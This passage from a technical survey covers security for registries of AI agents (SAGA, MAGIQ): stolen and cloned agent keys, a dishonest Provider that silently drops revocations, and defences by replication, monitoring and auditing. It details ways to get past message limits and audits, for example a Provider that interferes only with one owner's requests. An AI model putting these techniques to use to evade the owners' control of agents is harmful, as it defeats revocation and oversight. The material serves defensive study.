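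The thief could collect signatures to use later. TLS prevents this for new connections because the agent has to sign fresh values from the other side. MAGIQ's opening message doesn't include a value from the recipient, so a thief could have the module sign several of these messages in advance. They would be of little use without the TLS key, which is a good reason to protect both keys. Access tokens and the keys of open sessions may still be in the laptop's ordinary memory, where the thief can copy them.

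A secure enclave is a part of the processor that runs a program in isolation, even from the operating system, so it protects more than a single key. It can also prove to other machines which program it is running, but this proof doesn't necessarily show how many copies are running. Someone who controls the computer can start two copies of the same enclave and send different messages to each.

*No Forking Way* (2023), by Briongos, Karame and colleagues, studied 72 applications for Intel's SGX enclaves and found that about 20% were vulnerable to cloning, including some that used hardware counters. Such a counter lets a program recognise an old state when it starts, but two copies that start from the latest state can both pass the check. Briongos and colleagues built a detector that lets an enclave find copies of itself on the same machine. An agent that relies on an enclave to protect its message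 limits would need a similar check, or a record shared with the agents it contacts.

Existing identity standards provide some of the necessary parts. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software services, can give programs short-lived certificates and renew them automatically. DPoP, an extension to OAuth published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2023, requires a program to sign each request with the key its token is tied to. The server can supply a fresh value for the program to sign, which prevents a thief from using signatures collected in advance.

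These standards provide no way to distinguish the original from a clone that has the same key. Work specifically on AI agents is at an early stage, and the NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues leaves open how to manage agents' keys.

### When the Provider is dishonest

Most of these methods rely on the Provider to keep accurate records and carry out revocations. Laws and colleagues studied what happens if an attacker controls part of SAGA's Provider. They divided the Provider into a component that handles requests, one that decides who may contact whom, and a database, and carried out 16 attacks in six classes.

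| Class of attack | Example | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping owners out | Changing an owner's password during registration | 2 |
| Undermining attribution | Registering an owner without checking their identity | 1 |
| Taking private data | Copying an owner's email address and password | 2 |
| Preventing owners from managing agents | Discarding a request to revoke an agent | 2 |
| Allowing forbidden contact | Giving an agent all of another agent's one-time keys | 4 |
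| Blocking permitted contact | Deleting an agent's one-time keys | 5 |

The attack on revocation is especially serious after a theft. The Provider discards Alice's revocation request but replies that the revocation succeeded. Alice believes her agent is inactive, while the thief can keep obtaining new one-time keys. Even if she later discovers this and the operator repairs the Provider, nobody can undo the contacts the thief has already made.

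Laws and colleagues' strongest defence, Byzantine replication, needs four copies of the Provider to tolerate one dishonest copy and prevent it from discarding Alice's revocation. Throughput falls to about 1% of SAGA's, mainly because the copies exchange so many messages.

A separate program, the monitor, records each request before it reaches the Provider's software and reads the resulting database changes. It raises an alarm if the Provider reports that it has revoked Alice's agent but no matching change appears within a set time, which Laws and colleagues chose to be 100 milliseconds. The monitor detected every attack in their test after a brief delay. Monitoring retains about 95% of the throughput. Alice still has to trust whoever runs the monitor, which in their design may be the company that hosts the Provider.

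Auditing retains about 85% and doesn't require access to the Provider's machines. Auditors pose as ordinary users and make requests whose correct answers they already know. For example, an auditor registers an agent, revokes it and then tries to contact it. If the Provider still allows contact, the revocation has failed.

The expected time to detect a dishonest Provider is

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ),

where δ is the time between rounds of checks, m is the number of checks in each round, α is the chance that the Provider interferes with a request, and q is the chance that a check detects the interference. In the experiment, δ was 15 seconds, α was 0.3, q was 1, and three of the four checks were relevant to the attacks. This gives an expected time of about 23 seconds. If the Provider interfered with only one request in 1,000, the same checks would take about 83 minutes on average.

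The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. A Provider that discards only Alice's requests could pass everyone else's audits. Alice could test her own revocation by asking a friend's agent to request contact with hers, but the Provider might recognise the friend too. Monitoring seems better at detecting attacks on a particular person, because it checks everyone's requests.

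Full replication has low throughput, but its delay may be acceptable for important agents. The Provider and its defences added about 0.32 seconds to a task in ordinary SAGA, 0.33 to 0.34 seconds with monitoring or auditing, and 2.45 seconds with full replication. The language models took 8 to 34 seconds. Laws and colleagues also tested a mixed system that used full replication for one of the registry's ten parts and monitoring for the other nine, with an average delay of 0.63 seconds. An operator could put agents that handle payments in the replicated part and the rest in the monitored parts.

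Neither replication nor auditing protects private data. A dishonest component can follow every step correctly while copying Alice's email address and password. Monitoring would probably also miss the copying if it left no trace in the requests or the database. With her password, an attacker might be able to log in as Alice and change her agent's contact policy, because she doesn't sign the policy. The attacker would also need her signing key to register a new agent or add one-time keys in SAGA.

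### When the thief has the owner's key

Avizheh and colleagues rely on trusted hardware to protect the owner's signing software, which runs on the same device as the agents in their experiments. If Alice instead keeps her signing key in an ordinary file on that device, an intruder who takes over her calendar agent may also be able to copy the key. MAGIQ's security theorem assumes that owners are trusted, so it doesn't cover this theft.

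The thief could then sign message budgets without Alice's software. Suppose Alice allows ten messages in a session and Carol allows 20. The thief can sign a budget of 1,000, but Carol's orchestrator will still stop at 20. If the Provider allows 15 sessions, the thief's total rises from 150 messages to 300. Only Carol's and the Provider's limits remain, and Alice can no longer stop new sessions by refusing to sign.

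A thief who also had Alice's password could raise her limit on the number of sessions, although Carol's limit would still apply. The thief might also register new agents in Alice's name, if the certificate authority issued certificates for them. Revoking the original calendar agent wouldn't stop these new agents, and any harmful messages they signed would appear to come from Alice's agents.

Even with the signing key in hardware, the agent might be able to request signatures. A separate device, such as Alice's phone, would offer more protection if it showed her the recipient and the message budget before signing. Alice might tire of approving every session and start accepting requests without reading them. For a task planned in advance, MAGIQ needs only one signature for all the sessions, so she could approve the whole plan at once.

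SAGA makes it easier than MAGIQ does to keep the owner's key away from the agent. Alice, the owner, needs her key to register an agent and to sign new batches of one-time keys, but not each time her agent opens a conversation. She could keep it on another device that she connects only occasionally. MAGIQ gives her more control over individual sessions, but her signing key has to be available much more often.

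If a thief copies the owner's key, replacing the agent's keys isn't enough. The certificate authority has to revoke Alice's certificate and issue a new one, and the Provider has to confirm her identity again before accepting it. Alice then has to sign new records for all her agents. Neither SAGA nor MAGIQ describes a procedure for this. Until other agents learn that the old certificate is invalid, they may accept signatures from both Alice and the thief.
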